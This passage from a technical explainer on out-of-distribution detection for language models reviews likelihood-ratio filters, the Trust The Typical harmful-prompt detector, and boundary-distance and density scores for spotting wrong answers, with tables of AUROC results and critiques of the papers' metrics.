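| Question | 21.4% | 13.0% | 24.6% | 38.7% |
| Answer alone | 63.8% | 61.4% | 90.8% | 88.8% |
| Answer, given the question | 73.9% | 75.1% | 39.2% | 13.1% |

The ratio on the question did worse than chance every time, possibly because this kind of fine-tuning often trains only on the answers, so the model may not get better at predicting questions from its own field. Zhang and colleagues write that the answer-alone ratio consistently outperforms the others, but the conditional ratio was better on maths. The answer-alone ratio is the safest choice because it never fell below chance. However, it would be a weak filter for the homework helper, and the system would have to generate an answer before it could reject the question.

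### Accepted prompts as the reference

A deployer can also define the reference directly by collecting acceptable inputs. Trust The Typical, Ganguly and colleagues' detector of harmful prompts, uses about 40,000 harmless prompts as its reference, mostly from public instruction datasets.

The detector computes four numbers for each of its three frozen sentence encoders. The first two use a ball around each reference prompt, just large enough to include that prompt's $k$ nearest neighbours among the reference prompts. They indicate whether the new prompt lies in any of these balls and how many contain it. The other two use a ball around the new prompt that includes its $k$ nearest neighbours among the other test prompts. They indicate whether any reference prompts lie in this ball and what share of them do. A model fitted only to harmless prompts combines the 12 numbers into one score.

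The last two numbers make the results look better than they might be in use. A harmful prompt in a test set full of harmful prompts has close neighbours, so its ball is small and probably contains no reference prompts. If it arrived among ordinary traffic, its nearest neighbours could be harmless prompts farther away, and its larger ball could contain many reference prompts. When Ganguly and colleagues removed these two numbers, FPR95 on four benchmarks rose from 0.1–1.6% to 21–35%.

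They describe FPR95 as the share of safe prompts flagged when the threshold catches 95% of harmful ones, but their figures fit the opposite definition, the share of harmful prompts accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of safe ones. For one test with 46 harmful prompts and 250 safe ones, they report 4.35%, which is 2 out of 46 and cannot be a share of 250. Their 2.0% on offensive tweets is therefore probably the share of those tweets that the detector accepted. They give 75.2% for the best baseline on these tweets, but that figure belongs to DuoGuard, a classifier trained on harmful examples. Perspective, a service that rates the toxicity of comments, did better, with 51.7%.

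The next table compares the detector's AUROC when it uses a one-class support vector machine, a model that learns a boundary around normal data, with the best AUROC of any other method.

| Benchmark | Trust The Typical | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive tweets) | 99.4% | 92.1% (Perspective) |
| Civil Comments (toxic comments) | 96.8% | 97.1% (Perspective) |
| AdvBench (harmful instructions) | 95.8% | 89.1% (OpenAI moderation) |
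| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 81.0% | 88.9% (Llama Guard) |
| BeaverTails (harmful questions) | 60.8% | 85.3% (DuoGuard) |
| XSTest (prompts that test for excessive refusal) | 58.0% | 84.2% (DuoGuard) |

The detector works well on offensive tweets and comments, which look very different from instructions to an assistant. It is much weaker on BeaverTails and XSTest, where a harmful prompt can be worded like an ordinary question. The same pattern appears with changes of source and withheld classes. On pairs of preferred and rejected answers from Anthropic's hh-rlhf dataset, which may differ by only a few words, no method did significantly better than chance. Ganguly and colleagues attribute this to the data, since even the preferred answers contain a lot of profanity.

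Some of the strongest results lack a necessary control for topic. The detector separated harmful prompts about human resources from safe prompts with an AUROC of 99.8%, but the safe prompts came from general collections, so it may have reacted to the topic instead of the harm. A fairer test would include harmless questions about human resources from the same source as the harmful ones.

A detector that reacts to topic would be useful for the homework helper. If the school fitted such a detector to the requests it accepts, the ibuprofen question should count as an outlier, regardless of what was in the language model's pretraining data. The extra computation need not be a problem, since checking the output about every 20 words during generation added 1.5% to the running time for 500 prompts and 6% for 5,000.

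### An unusual input is not a wrong answer

As with summaries, an answer's quality is separate from the input's familiarity. The maths model may still know from pretraining whether ibuprofen is risky for people with asthma, and it may get an ordinary maths problem wrong. Some recent work nonetheless uses OOD detection methods to find wrong answers, often called hallucinations.

Liu, Pourreza and colleagues treat each next-token prediction as a classification, with every token in the vocabulary as a class. The model's last layer turns the text so far into a vector $z$. Each token $v$ has a weight vector $w_v$ and a bias $b_v$, and the most likely next token $\hat{c}$ is the one with the highest $w_v^{\top} z + b_v$. They then measure how close $z$ is to the boundary where another token $c$ would overtake it:

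$$\frac{\big|(w_{\hat{c}} - w_c)^{\top} z + b_{\hat{c}} - b_c\big|}{\lVert w_{\hat{c}} - w_c\rVert \; \lVert z - \mu\rVert}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of $z$ over the training data. The method averages this distance over likely alternative tokens and then over the whole answer. A small average distance suggests an error.

Suppose the model chooses between "bank" and "library", with weight vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), no biases and $\mu = 0$. At $z = (3, 1)$ it chooses "bank", and the distance is $2/(\sqrt{2} \times 3.16) = 0.45$. At $z = (2.2, 1.8)$ it still chooses "bank", but the distance is only 0.10. A second score, which measures how closely $z$ points in the direction of the chosen token's weight vector, falls from 0.95 to 0.77.

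The true $\mu$ is unknown because it depends on the pretraining data. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues replace it with the point where the logits of all tokens differ least, which is zero for a model without biases. This worked better than an average computed from the task's training questions. With the second score, AUROC was 66.1% instead of 62.8% on questions about everyday knowledge. But with this replacement, the score no longer compares the input with any reference text and measures only how undecided the model is between tokens.

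The table shows AUROC for detecting wrong answers. The models are Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion. CSQA contains questions about everyday knowledge, and GSM8K and AQuA contain maths problems.

| Model and questions | Perplexity | Best of ten baselines | Boundary distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, CSQA | 63.2% | 66.0% | 69.2% |
| Llama, GSM8K | 69.6% | 74.3% | 76.4% |
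| Llama, AQuA | 72.9% | 72.9% | 76.2% |
| Qwen, CSQA | 61.9% | 68.0% | 72.5% |
| Qwen, GSM8K | 71.5% | 76.2% | 77.2% |
| Qwen, AQuA | 71.7% | 74.2% | 78.2% |

The gains over the best baseline are consistent but modest, between 1.0 and 4.5 percentage points. The advantage can shrink when answers are only a few tokens long, as in the trivia dataset TriviaQA. These tests compare right and wrong answers to the same kind of question, so they do not measure OOD detection. They show that an uncertainty measure from OOD detection also helps to predict errors, but not that wrong answers come from unfamiliar inputs or that the score would flag the ibuprofen question.

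*Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (2025) computes the Mahalanobis distance between each generated token's embedding and a reference distribution in several layers. A regression then combines these distances with the probability of the whole answer to predict truthfulness. The experiments measure the prediction rejection ratio, which is 1 if discarding the most uncertain answers removes the worst ones first and 0 if it does no better than discarding at random. For Gemma 2 9B, sequence probability alone scored 0.77 on TriviaQA but only 0.19 on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. A model can be confident when it repeats a popular error, so a second signal could help on such questions.

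The combination resembles the sum of perplexity and distance that Ren and colleagues used to predict quality, but its weights are learned. The regression is fitted to answer quality, so its weights reflect which distances are associated with errors. A good result would not prove that the same weighted sum detects OOD inputs, since detecting them might require quite different weights.

### Outlier losses for generative models

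Few if any studies from 2026 train a large generative model itself with an entropy-based or contrastive outlier loss. Recent detectors mostly leave the language model frozen and train a small component on top, as AP-OOD does, or apply the loss to a classifier. The closest test is still from 2018, by Hendrycks and colleagues, who used small recurrent models.

One likely reason is that this loss harms text generation. A developer could avoid that by using the loss to train a separate set of LoRA matrices and switching them on only for detection. It is an open question whether this would work better than a frozen model with a distance score.

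Zhang and colleagues used outliers with a generative model in another way. When spam was available, they fine-tuned a second copy of the model on it with the ordinary next-token loss, and used this copy in place of the base model in the ratio. Neither copy had to be trained to predict any text badly. With the 7B model, AUROC on text messages rose from 86.6% to 100.0%, and it was at least 99.8% on the two email collections for which they report both settings. The test spam came from the same collections as the training spam, so the results do not show how well the method would detect a new kind of outlier.
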